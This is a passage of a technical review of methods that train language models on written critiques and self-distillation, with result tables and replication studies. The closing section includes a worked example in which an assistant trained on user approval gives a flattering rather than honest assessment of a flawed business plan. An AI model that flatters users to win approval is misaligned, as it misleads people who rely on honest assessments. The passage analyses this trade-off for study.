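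$$A_i=R(x_0,y_1^i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(x_0,y_0^j)$$

If two of eight first answers are right and all eight revisions are right, each revision gets an advantage of 0.75. The update disappears once the model answers correctly without help. With the same first answers, a wrong revision caused by a misleading critique gets an advantage of -0.25, so the base reward still discourages the model from following bad advice.

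Subtracting this baseline would leave the expected gradient unchanged with the importance weights, but changes it without them, because the model samples revisions from one distribution and the update applies to another. The baseline therefore affects what the model learns as well as how noisy the gradient is. Switching from the GRPO baseline to the first-answer baseline clearly improved the results. Song and colleagues also tried training the model to imitate only the correct revisions, which is simpler but doesn't use the failed ones, and this did worse.

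### Learning to predict the critique

The second method, RLTF-FM, uses feedback modelling, which makes the critique itself a training target. The model reads a question and its own answer and learns to predict what the critic wrote, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues alongside. The combined objective is

$$J(\pi)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_h-\log\pi(c_h\mid x_h,y_h)\Big]$$

where $J$ is the total reward over both answers, $c_h$ is the critique of answer $y_h$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction task.

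Learning to predict critiques such as "the index is one too high for lists of odd length" may indirectly help the model write the right index. The model uses the same network for both tasks, so features that help it detect a wrong index may also help it avoid writing one. Song and colleagues support this explanation by analysing a simplified model that learns from a fixed set of attempts. When only 1 per cent of attempts succeed, a reward-only learner needs on the order of 100 attempts to estimate one component of the gradient reliably. Critiques also provide a signal after failures. Under an assumption about how varied the critiques are, they can train features that the rare rewards barely affect.

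Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 as the critic. These are the scores for first answers, without any critique at test time. The first six rows give the share of correct answers and the last two use a scale from 1 to 10:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with revision | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 0.058 | 0.373 | 0.352 | 0.802 | 0.880 |
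| Binary Matrix puzzles | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.950 | 0.976 | 0.978 |
| Shortest Path puzzles | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.384 | 0.830 | 0.905 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO problems | 0.376 | 0.526 | 0.523 | 0.548 | 0.567 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath problems | 0.376 | 0.558 | 0.578 | 0.598 | 0.636 |
| AIME 2024, trained on DAPO problems | 0.025 | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.088 | 0.083 |
| LitBench, story writing | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
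| WritingBench, varied writing | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains are very large on the puzzles and much smaller in mathematics. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, the best result is about one more problem solved than with GRPO. Song and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the training and test problems match. Feedback Descent, which changes no parameters, stayed at 0.055 on Knights and Knaves but reached 8.25 on LitBench, well above GRPO.

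Training with revision alone raised the Binary Matrix score from 0.125 to 0.950, which is an exception to the claim that learning to revise does little for first answers. Part of the gain from critiques may come from the critic's greater knowledge. The results show that a strong model's comments can improve a weaker model, but they don't show how much the weaker model would gain from a critic of its own size.

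### Re-reading the first answer

Hübotter and colleagues do without a second answer. In their algorithm, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), the model recalculates the probabilities of its first answer with the feedback in view. The feedback $f$ can be an error message or another attempt from the same group that succeeded. The model with this extra context is the *self-teacher*, and the model without it is the student. The advantage is the same log ratio that Kleine Buening and colleagues used for users' replies, but SDPO can also calculate it for tokens $v$ that the model could have written at position $t$ and did not:

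$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before position $t$. The full version of SDPO covers the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to $n$. It writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Suppose the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.08, while the self-teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.78. The plus sign then has an advantage of about -1.5 and the bracket about 2.3. Training therefore makes the plus sign less likely and the bracket more likely, even though the model never wrote the corrected version.

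The update treats the self-teacher's probabilities as fixed and moves the student's towards them. The self-teacher adds little computing time because recalculating probabilities is much faster than generating text. Training was unstable when the self-teacher always used the student's latest parameters, and accuracy peaked at 36.1 per cent in one comparison. It reached 49.3 per cent when the self-teacher's parameters followed a slow-moving average of the student's, and 48.8 per cent when they stayed fixed.

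Hübotter and colleagues ran experiments on science questions and tool use in which successful attempts were the only feedback. Averaged over the tasks and two models, SDPO reached 70.2 per cent and GRPO 66.6 per cent, though GRPO did better in biology with both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's. In one comparison of chemistry answers, GRPO's was 5,549 tokens long and included the phrase "Wait I'm going in circles".

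They then provided error messages and failed tests as feedback on 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench v6. Qwen3-8B reached 48.8 per cent with SDPO and 41.2 per cent with GRPO, and SDPO needed a quarter as many attempts to match GRPO's final score. During training, the model saw results from a random half of the validation tests, so the scores don't measure performance on entirely unseen tests.

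SDPO can also learn before the first success, when GRPO has no signal. Hübotter and colleagues trained the model on individual programming problems for which fewer than 3 per cent of sets of 64 attempts initially contained a correct solution. SDPO found solutions with about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a long conversation with feedback needed.

SDPO depends on the model interpreting the feedback correctly. The reward determines which attempts can serve as examples but doesn't appear in the loss, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that SDPO's advantages are biased estimates for maximising expected reward. SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size in the Qwen3 family, and it did worse than GRPO on the small Qwen2.5-1.5B.

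### A better teacher can make the student worse

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that an SDPO-style update, which moves the student towards the teacher, can lower the student's reward even when the teacher's average reward is higher than the student's.

SDPO's original loss is the *reverse KL divergence*, which averages the log ratio between student and teacher over what the student would write. For an idealised small update of size $\eta$, the expected reward changes by approximately

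$$-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left(r(y),\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_T(y)}\right)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The change is negative if the answers that the student favours more than the teacher does tend to have high rewards. Here is an example with three possible answers and $\eta=0.1$:

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | After reverse KL update | After moving directly towards teacher |
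|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.070 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.678 | 0.680 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.251 | 0.225 |
| Average reward | | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.409 | 0.435 |

Both updates take probability away from the mediocre answer. The reverse KL update moves most of it to the bad answer, because the student already assigns that answer four times the probability of the excellent one. If the teacher stayed fixed and the student could copy it exactly, both methods would eventually reach the teacher's reward. The temporary shift toward the bad answer matters more when the teacher keeps changing or training stops early.

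Their method, DistIL, is based on DAgger, a 2011 imitation learning algorithm in which an expert advises the learner in situations that the learner's own actions have led to. DistIL minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[-\sum_t\sum_v\pi_T(v\mid s_t)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the question and the answer so far. The inner sum weights each token by the teacher's probability, so an idealised small update moves the student directly towards the teacher. It can also use sampled suggestions instead of probabilities, so the teacher could be a person or an outside model.

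DistIL also makes earlier choices less likely if they lead to later disagreement with the teacher, which it measures by adding up the disagreement after each token. SDPO's gradient treats the text before each token as given. If a program for computing a median skips the sorting step, and the teacher's predictions differ from the model's only several lines later, SDPO doesn't use that difference to discourage skipping the sort. In a two-step problem that Agrawal and colleagues constructed, the local gradient, which ignores later disagreement, stops at an average reward of 1/3, while the full gradient reaches 2/5.

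The student is guaranteed to improve only if the teacher has higher expected reward than the student, the student can move toward the teacher, and the distribution of situations stays fixed. A separate result bounds how far the student falls short of the teacher during training, but neither result implies that the teacher does well on the target objective.

DistIL averaged 76.1 per cent on science questions with Qwen3-8B, compared with 73.0 for SDPO and 71.1 for the better version of GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, the scores were 48.2, 46.7 and 40.5 respectively. Agrawal and colleagues also trained models on 738 mathematics problems chosen for their extreme difficulty, with full reference solutions as feedback. GRPO left the models' scores unchanged, while DistIL gave the best results on most tests. On AIME 2025, DistIL beat the next-best method by 3.8 points with a four-billion-parameter model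 and by 1.4 with Qwen3-8B.

### Critiques for a whole group of failures

Critiques of several failed programs can be more useful together than separately, because one program may sort correctly and another may choose the right index, even if neither passes. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method that puts all the failed attempts and their critiques into one prompt and has the model write new answers from it.

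If every original attempt failed, GOLF replaces one of them with a successful new answer. In a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 0.875 and each remaining failure gets -0.125. GRPO would have had no signal from the original eight failures. GOLF keeps the token-level importance ratios but compresses them into the range from 0 to 1, which also introduces some bias. It trains the model to write refinements as well, which supplies better examples later.

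On chat and writing tests, GOLF raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 24.3 to 50.2. Critique-GRPO, which uses critiques without pooling attempts, reached 40.9. Nearly half of the gap between the two methods comes from one of the six scores in the average, a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length. With Qwen3-8B, GOLF averaged 69.3 and the strongest alternative averaged 67.1. Huang and colleagues report that GOLF matched the final performance of a version of GRPO with the same judge in about 2.2 times fewer training steps.

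*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) requests a critique only when every attempt fails. The critic summarises the failures and suggests fixes, and the model tries again with that summary inserted into its reasoning. If some new attempts pass and others fail, GRPO compares them. If all pass, the method contrasts them with the previous failures. If all fail again, it can request another critique. It makes no update if it runs out of rounds.

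This limits the extra computation to questions that would otherwise be wasted. However, when some of the new attempts pass, the update reinforces answers given with the critique present. The model improves without the critique only if it carries over what it learned, which is the problem Song and colleagues designed RLTF-SD to address. The learning did carry over in Li and colleagues' tests, where Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 46.3 per cent on mathematics, science and general reasoning. Critique-GRPO reached 42.8 per cent and GRPO 39.6, slightly ahead of SDPO and RLTF-FM.

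### Asking for an answer that would earn praise

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, place the critique before the question and train the model to reproduce the answer that received it. The critique might be "correct and clear" for a good answer and "incoherent and incomplete" for a poor one. When someone uses the model, the prompt includes a positive critique, and the model writes an answer to match.

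If training succeeds, this *feedback-conditional policy* follows Bayes' rule:

$$\pi(y\mid x,c)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,p(c\mid x,y)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c\mid x,y)$ is the probability that the critic writes $c$ about answer $y$. Suppose the original model writes a correct median program 20 per cent of the time, and the critic writes "correct and clear" about 90 per cent of correct programs and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Asking for that critique raises the share of correct programs to $0.18/(0.18+0.08)$, or about 69 per cent.

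The method can use mixed comments such as "correct but verbose" without anyone having to decide how many points to deduct for verbosity. After the initial training, the model writes new answers when given positive critiques, a critic comments on those answers, and training continues on the new pairs of answers and comments. This corrects cases where a positive critique did not lead to a good answer.

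Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5-nano as the critic. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent after the initial training and to 38.7 after the later rounds, about the same as GRPO's 38.4. The model used the critique requested in the prompt, answering 68.5 per cent of MATH500 questions correctly when asked for a fully positive critique and 17.1 per cent when asked for a fully negative one.

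The loss contains no numerical reward, but Luo and colleagues used correctness to select the initial pairs and used the critic's scores to identify positive comments. Praise for concise answers created a feedback loop that made answers shorter and shorter and training unstable. Removing comments about length solved this.

### What each method keeps of the critique

The methods pass different parts of a critique on to the model's parameters:

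| Method | What the model learns from | Role of the base reward in the update |
|---|---|---|
| RLTF-SD | Revised answers | Scores each revision |
| RLTF-FM | The words of the critique | Trains the answers separately |
| SDPO | Changes in token probabilities | Selects successful examples |
| DistIL | The teacher's token choices, including later disagreements | Selects successful examples when there is no richer feedback |
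| GOLF | A successful answer based on several critiques | Accepts or rejects new answers |
| MulFeRL | Differences between successful and failed attempts | Decides when to request a critique and what to reinforce |
| Feedback-conditional policy | Which answers go with which critiques | None, apart from selecting data |

These differences matter most when a critique concerns something the base reward doesn't measure. Suppose a program that computes a median passes every test, and the reviewer writes "raise an error on an empty list". In the usual RLTF-SD setup, a passing answer ends the exchange, so the model never revises it. GOLF builds its refinement prompt only from failed attempts, and MulFeRL wouldn't request the comment. SDPO's standard prompt treats the passing program as a correct solution and omits further feedback. A model trained with RLTF-FM could learn to predict the comment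 without changing how it writes programs.

The feedback-conditional policy could keep the comment and later be prompted for a program whose error handling would earn praise. SDPO could also use the comment if the designer showed the self-teacher comments on successful programs. The tests would then not show whether the resulting change was an improvement, so the designer would have to rely on the reviewer.

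## Whether training on critiques raises the target reward

Self-distillation methods such as SDPO move a model towards the probabilities it assigns after reading feedback. This doesn't guarantee the high reward the designer wants on new problems, where the model has no feedback to read.

### Which updates raise the reward

Let $J(\theta)$ be the expected reward on problems the model hasn't trained on. If training moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the direction $g$, the reward changes by

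$$J(\theta+\eta g)-J(\theta)\approx\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta J(\theta),\,g\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors component by component and adds up the results. A small enough step along the update raises the reward if the inner product is positive and lowers it if it is negative. For example, if the policy gradient is (3, 4) and the update is (4, -2), the inner product is $12-8=4$, so a small step raises the reward even though it decreases the second parameter, which the gradient would increase. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both vectors gives the *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for identical directions, -1 for opposite ones and about 0.18 here.

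Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, prove that imitating a teacher follows the policy gradient exactly if the teacher is optimal in a particular sense. For a single question with a reward $R$ of 0 or 1, the optimal teacher is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy earns the most reward after a penalty of strength $\beta$ for departing from the student. Its log ratio to the student is

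$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}=\frac{R(y)}{\beta}-\log Z$$

SDPO-style training uses such a log ratio as the advantage. The term $\log Z$ is the same for every answer, so it acts as a baseline and cancels from the expected gradient, leaving the policy gradient multiplied by $1/\beta$. If the loss averages over the teacher's answers instead of the student's, the policy gradient is multiplied by $(e^{1/\beta}-1)/Z$. This puts more weight on hard questions, because $Z$ grows with the student's success rate. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 1.69 for a question the student answers correctly 1 per cent of the time and 0.67 for one it answers correctly 90 per cent of the time.

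The optimal teacher raises the probability of every correct answer by one factor and lowers the probability of every wrong answer by another. A teacher that has read one correct program may not do this. Suppose the student, asked to compute a median, writes one of three programs: a correct one that sorts the list (probability 0.2), a correct one that calls a library function (0.2), or a wrong one that sorts the list (0.6). After reading a correct program that sorts the list, the teacher gives these programs probabilities of 0.6, 0.05 and 0.35. The teacher is right 65 per cent of the time and the student 40 per cent. But the log ratios of the teacher's probabilities to the student's are 1.10, -1.39 and -0.54, so the update discourages the correct library program more than the wrong program.

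### New coding problems

The original SDPO experiments on LiveCodeBench held back half of each problem's tests during training, but trained and evaluated the model on the same 131 problems. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also points out this overlap. A model can do well on such an evaluation by learning the solutions to those particular problems.

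Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into two equal halves, trained on one and tested on the other. They ran SDPO and GRPO for 200 steps with four random seeds each. These are the changes in percentage points:

| Model | SDPO, training problems, tests used in training | SDPO, training problems, held-out tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | -2.5 | +3.7 |
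| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | -0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | -9.9 | +2.6 |

Most of SDPO's gain carried over to new tests of the training problems, but none carried over to new problems. A program that passes one half of a problem's tests is usually correct and passes the other half too, so holding back tests does little to detect memorised solutions. Qwen3-14B also wrote fewer distinct solutions to each training problem after SDPO than after GRPO.

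Each half has about 65 problems, so one problem changes the score by roughly 1.5 points, and SDPO's changes on the two Qwen models are small. The loss on Olmo is much clearer, with SDPO finishing at 21.0 per cent and GRPO at 34.1.

Which method did better also depended on how long training ran. After 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, SDPO led on the training problems with all three models. GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps, while SDPO kept its lead on Olmo.

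### Losses in other subjects

SDPO's original gains in science and tool use don't have the same flaw, because those experiments evaluated on separate questions. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on all five. In the subject it had trained on, the model averaged 66.1 per cent with SDPO and 67.0 with GRPO, up from 49.6 before training. SDPO was clearly better in chemistry and GRPO in tool use.

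Training on any of the four sciences with SDPO lowered average accuracy in the other subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it by 0.9 to 1.6. For example, accuracy in tool use fell from 57.9 to 12.5 per cent after SDPO training on physics, although this result varied widely between seeds. The pattern reversed for training on tool use, where SDPO raised average accuracy in the other subjects by 0.9 points and GRPO lowered it by 2.1.

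### Giving the teacher the wrong solution

On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a related method by Zhao and colleagues, gives the teacher a reference solution to a mathematics problem. Their experiments used Qwen3 models, which can reason at length before answering ("thinking mode") or answer more directly. The teacher had thinking mode on and the student had it off, which gave the teacher a second advantage besides the reference solution.

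Adhinarta and colleagues separated the two by changing what the teacher read. These are Qwen3-8B's average percentage scores on three mathematics competitions with thinking mode off. Its average before training was 19.3%.

| What the teacher read besides the problem | Teacher's thinking mode on | Teacher's thinking mode off |
|---|---|---|
| The correct reference solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |
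| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |

Giving the teacher the solution to a different problem worked as well as giving it the right one, and giving it no solution worked better than either. Without a thinking teacher, there was almost no gain. Students of thinking teachers learned to think even with thinking mode off. Their answers became 2.7 to 5.8 times as long, and they often ended a stretch of reasoning with the marker that closes a thinking block. With the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, a thinking teacher worked better with a solution than without one, but the solution to a different problem worked slightly better than the right one.

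Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern on five competitions. With Qwen3-4B, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 15.2 points higher than students whose teachers also saw the solution. With Qwen3-8B, they scored 8.6 points higher. The difference with Qwen3-1.7B was 1.4 points, which could be chance.

### The direction of the update

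Adhinarta and colleagues also measured the gradients directly. For each method, they compared the gradient on training problems with the GRPO gradient on new problems, which estimates the direction that raises reward there. The cosine similarities for coding were:

| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | -0.167 ± 0.063 |
| Qwen3-14B | +0.070 ± 0.042 | +0.013 ± 0.112 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.422 ± 0.091 | +0.062 ± 0.028 |

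On Qwen3-8B, a small SDPO step should therefore lower the reward on new problems. The value for Qwen3-14B is too uncertain to show whether the step would raise or lower the reward. In mathematics, all 24 combinations of Qwen model and OPSD variant had negative similarities, between -0.205 and -0.067. On Olmo, the OPSD variants had small positive similarities that could be chance. The self-distillation gradients hardly varied between seeds, while GRPO's were very noisy. Self-distillation therefore provided a consistent signal, but it did not reliably point towards higher reward on new problems.

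These measurements are good evidence that the teachers are not optimal in the sense of the proposition, but they predict the result of a full training run less well. OPSD with a thinking teacher had a similarity of -0.160 on Qwen3-8B and still raised its score from 19.3 to 33.1. Ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions had a similarity of -0.075 and raised the score to 50.0. The inner product describes one small step from the starting model. Over hundreds of steps, the model can learn a different way of answering, such as reasoning at length, which the first gradient doesn't reveal.

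### Evidence about the content of feedback

Song and colleagues tested critiques more directly than a teacher that reads only a reference solution can. They replaced each critique with a single sentence telling the model whether its previous answer was correct. The model still got a second attempt, scored by the base reward. On Knights and Knaves puzzles and on MATH500, RLTF-SD worked better with full critiques than with this sentence, both on first answers and after revision. Since a correct first answer normally ended the exchange, the sentence gave the model little it couldn't infer from being asked to try again.

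Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts doesn't teach the model to give the revised answer first, and under that training the full critiques made no such difference to its first answers on the puzzles. The ablation shows that the second attempt alone doesn't explain all of RLTF-SD's gains.

*Surprisal-Guided Selection* (Barnes, 2026) found no benefit from feedback when a 120-billion-parameter model wrote code for graphics processors. The reward was the code's speedup over a reference version. Barnes briefly adapted the model to five test tasks with SDPO and measured the share of programs that were correct and faster than the reference. This share was 26.3 per cent when SDPO's teacher was given compiler errors, running times and other execution feedback, and 30.4 per cent when it was given only the prompt.

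The version with feedback scored 3 to 5 points lower with all three random seeds, but five tasks are too few for a general conclusion. Ordinary sampling without adaptation reached 39.8 per cent, so the experiment mainly compared two updates that lowered performance. Barnes suggests that feedback adds little when the reward already measures speed on a continuous scale. Feedback can explain more when the reward only records a pass or fail.

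### Expressions of doubt

Kim and colleagues attribute the losses to the way a model writes when it already knows the answer. They gave 100 moderately difficult mathematics problems to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different amounts of help, and counted its uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| Help given to the model | Right answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
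|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| A solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| The full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Help such as seeing the full solution makes a model's answers more accurate and more confident, but a student that learns to copy the confidence has to answer without that help. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on two sets of 800 correct answers. Its score on AIME 2024 fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent when the answers had been written with the solution in view, but only to 51.0 per cent when they had been written without help. Correctness alone therefore didn't make the answers good training examples.

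The two sets also differed greatly in length, so Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test. They trained with GRPO but penalised the ten doubt words wherever they appeared, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and less accurate, though accuracy fell less than with SDPO. This supports the idea that expressing doubt improves accuracy, but the penalty also disrupted useful uses of words such as "check", which may explain part of the drop.

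Their explanation also accounts for gains on narrow tasks. The chemistry dataset in which SDPO did well has 2,400 questions but only six main types, and a model that has practised all six has less need to question its approach. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on up to 128 mathematics problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores with much shorter answers. With 512 problems, it fell behind GRPO. On competition problems outside the training set, GRPO improved as the number of training problems grew, while SDPO hurt performance most when it trained on few problems.

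### Lost search

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, studied five models that had already learned to reason at length. On-policy self-distillation lowered each model's average competition score, by up to 17 per cent of its original value. The trained models matched or beat their original versions when answers were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. They scored lower than the originals at limits of around 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models gained from exploring several approaches.

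Training answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, which might have taught the models to stop early. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because under the same limit Qwen3-1.7B's score rose from 37.2 to 39.2 per cent when it learned from a larger teacher that saw only the problem. The score fell to 35.0 per cent when the larger teacher also read a worked solution.

Kaur and colleagues looked for *forks*, points in an answer where the teacher gave every possible next token a probability below 0.25. A model at a fork has several plausible ways to continue. When Qwen3-4B read a full solution, the median share of forks in its reasoning fell from about 8.3 to 3.5 per cent. In one example that ended in the right answer, the informed teacher strongly discouraged the word "but" where the student was reconsidering. Trained models also used fewer checking, backtracking and hedging words per 1,000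 tokens. Kaur and colleagues stress that these patterns accompany the loss of accuracy but don't prove what caused it.

### Scoring an answer without finding the error

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, propose that the teacher in self-distillation never looks for the student's mistake. It reads the solution and assigns probabilities to the student's tokens. Finding an error requires comparing the solution with the student's reasoning, which is a separate problem to solve.

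They tested this on wrong answers in which other models had marked the errors. A useful teacher should change its predictions more after an error than after earlier correct sentences, and should make the student's continuation less likely there. They measured both effects in standard deviations of the signal after correct sentences. To remove the effect of merely adding text, they subtracted the result with a solution or critique from a different problem. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles:

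| What the teacher read | Extra change in predictions at the error | Change in support for the student's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | -0.17 | +0.11 |
| Critique by GPT-5.2 | +0.75 | -0.62 |
| Critique by Qwen3-1.7B itself | +0.16 | -0.07 |

GPT-5.2 had access to the same solution when it wrote its critiques, so the critiques put available information into a form the teacher could use. Quoting the faulty sentence mainly helped the teacher react in the right place, and explaining the fault helped it move probability away from the student's continuation. After a critique, the teacher also more often predicted words such as "wait" and "but" at errors, which a full solution tends to suppress.

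Qiu and Agarwal's experiments support part of this account. When teachers could see the reference solution, they solved 41 to 64 per cent of problems that they almost never solved without it. They also recovered more often from a student's error. But when asked whether a partial solution was correct so far, they flagged only 13.0 to 25.5 per cent of those that contained an error. A teacher can recover by following the reference solution without noticing what the student did wrong.

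Asking a model for a written judgement is not enough to find most errors. Maniparambil and colleagues made the task easier by telling the critic that the answer was wrong and letting it list up to five errors. Qwen3-1.7B still quoted text within five sentences of a marked error in only about 20 per cent of its own wrong answers, compared with 57 to 67 per cent for GPT-5.2.

### Remedies

Maniparambil and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method. A critic writes a critique of a wrong answer, and the teacher rescores the answer given that critique. The update uses the new scores only for the sentence the critic quoted and the next 50 tokens. They added this to GRPO and to RLCSD, a method that keeps GRPO's reward-based advantage and uses a teacher to adjust it for each token. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on 320 Knights and Knaves puzzles for 100 steps and tested it on larger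 puzzles.

| Method | Critic | Accuracy on larger puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | None | 50.9% |
| GRPO with critiques | GPT-5-mini | 56.4% |
| RLCSD | None | 56.7% |
| RLCSD with critiques | GPT-5-mini | 60.6% |
| RLCSD with critiques | The model itself | 59.3% |

All these methods keep the base reward in the update, and all the additions to GRPO helped. The model's own critiques provided most of the benefit that GPT-5-mini's critiques did, and took 6 per cent of the training time. The test set had 300 larger puzzles, so the gain from adding critiques to GRPO is about 17 puzzles. No model was trained on critiques of answers to other puzzles, so it is unclear from the accuracy figures how much of the gain came from the content of the critiques and how much from other effects of the extra loss.

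A pilot also tested the critique signal when every attempt fails and GRPO has no gradient. It used a single random seed and four puzzles that the model had not solved in 64 attempts each. GRPO solved one by chance, and the critique-based method solved two of the other three.

Simpler changes reduce the damage without removing it. Kaur and colleagues found that teachers given only the final answer did less harm at long answer lengths than teachers given a full solution. Qwen3-4B averaged 59.1 per cent before training, 59.0 after training with thinking mode off, and 53.2 after training with it on. Kim and colleagues got better results from a fixed teacher than from one slowly updated to match the student, because updating the teacher passed on the student's growing confidence, which the teacher then reinforced. Qiu and Agarwal report that a variant called Purified OPSD preserved gains better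 during longer training.

### What the negative results leave open

In SDPO's defense, Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced its early lead on the problems it trained on. If the aim is to solve a particular set of hard problems, learning them is the purpose of training. Hübotter and colleagues used SDPO this way in their experiments on individual programming problems, so poor performance on other problems doesn't count against those experiments.

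The OPSD results concern reference solutions, so they don't show whether specific comments on a student's error help. Song and colleagues' ablation and Maniparambil and colleagues' measurements suggest that such comments carry more usable information. SDPO on coding problems included error messages, but the replication did not vary their content separately from the successful attempts that the teacher also read.

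Adhinarta and colleagues limit their conclusions to two recipes and two model families of up to 14 billion parameters. They did not test methods that keep GRPO's reward signal and use a teacher only to adjust it. RLTF-SD also falls outside their tests because it scores each revision with the base reward. All their tasks had answers that a program could check. Without such a check, as with most replies from users, GRPO is an alternative only if the designer first builds a reward.

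### Controls for a convincing experiment

An experiment that credits critiques for a higher reward has to rule out several other explanations:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Evaluation on problems absent from training, not just new tests of the same problems | The model memorised solutions |
| Critiques written about answers to other problems | Any text in the form of a critique has the same effect |
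| "Correct" or "incorrect" in place of the critique | A second attempt and one bit of feedback are enough |
| A teacher without feedback but with the same size and thinking mode | The teacher's other abilities produced the gain |
| GRPO with equal computing time, trained until progress stops | The method learns faster at first but finishes no higher |
| Tests in other subjects and with long answers allowed | The gain comes at the expense of broader reasoning |

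Comparing training with and without feedback also requires several random seeds, and both methods should use the same ones. In Barnes's experiment, scores varied by as much as 17 points between seeds, four times the average difference between the two methods.

Song and colleagues' ablation is a good starting point because it compares full critiques with a verdict alone and keeps the base reward in the update. A third group of models could train on critiques of other puzzles, and a fourth on critiques by a copy of the student. If full critiques still led to the best results on new types of puzzle, their content would be the most likely reason. The fourth group would show how much of the gain depends on a stronger critic.

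## Combining several signals in one objective

When an agent learns from both the base reward and other feedback, the designer must decide what to do when the two conflict. Researchers who study this problem usually call the most important reward the *primary reward* and the others *auxiliary rewards*.

The most common way to combine several signals is a weighted sum. Suppose a user asks an assistant to assess a business plan that has a serious flaw. An honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.4 on user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If the primary reward has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of $w$, the honest answer's total is $1+0.4w$ and the flattering answer's total is $0.7+0.9w$. The flattering answer has the higher total when $w$ is above 0.6.

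The other main methods aim at different optima:

| Method | What training aims to maximise | Best policy in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Primary reward plus $w$ times approval | Always honest if $w$ is below 0.6, always flattering if it is above |
| Constraint | Approval, provided that the average primary reward stays above a floor | With a floor of 0.9, honest two times in three |
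| Strict priority | Primary reward, with approval deciding only between policies that tie | Always honest |
| Exploration only | Primary reward alone | Always honest |

Algorithms usually enforce a constraint with a penalty whose weight adapts during training, so the designer only has to choose the floor. In the example, the learner maximises approval plus $\lambda$ times the primary reward. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ when the average primary reward is below the floor of 0.9 and lowers it when the average is above. The two answers score equally at $\lambda=5/3$, which is the same trade-off as $w=0.6$.

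Strict priority and using approval only for exploration lead to different results only when answers tie on the primary reward. If a tactful honest answer also scored 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.6 on approval, strict priority would rank it above the blunt one, while a learner that used approval only for exploration would end up ranking them equally. Floors and priorities make most sense when the signals measure separate goals.

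### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

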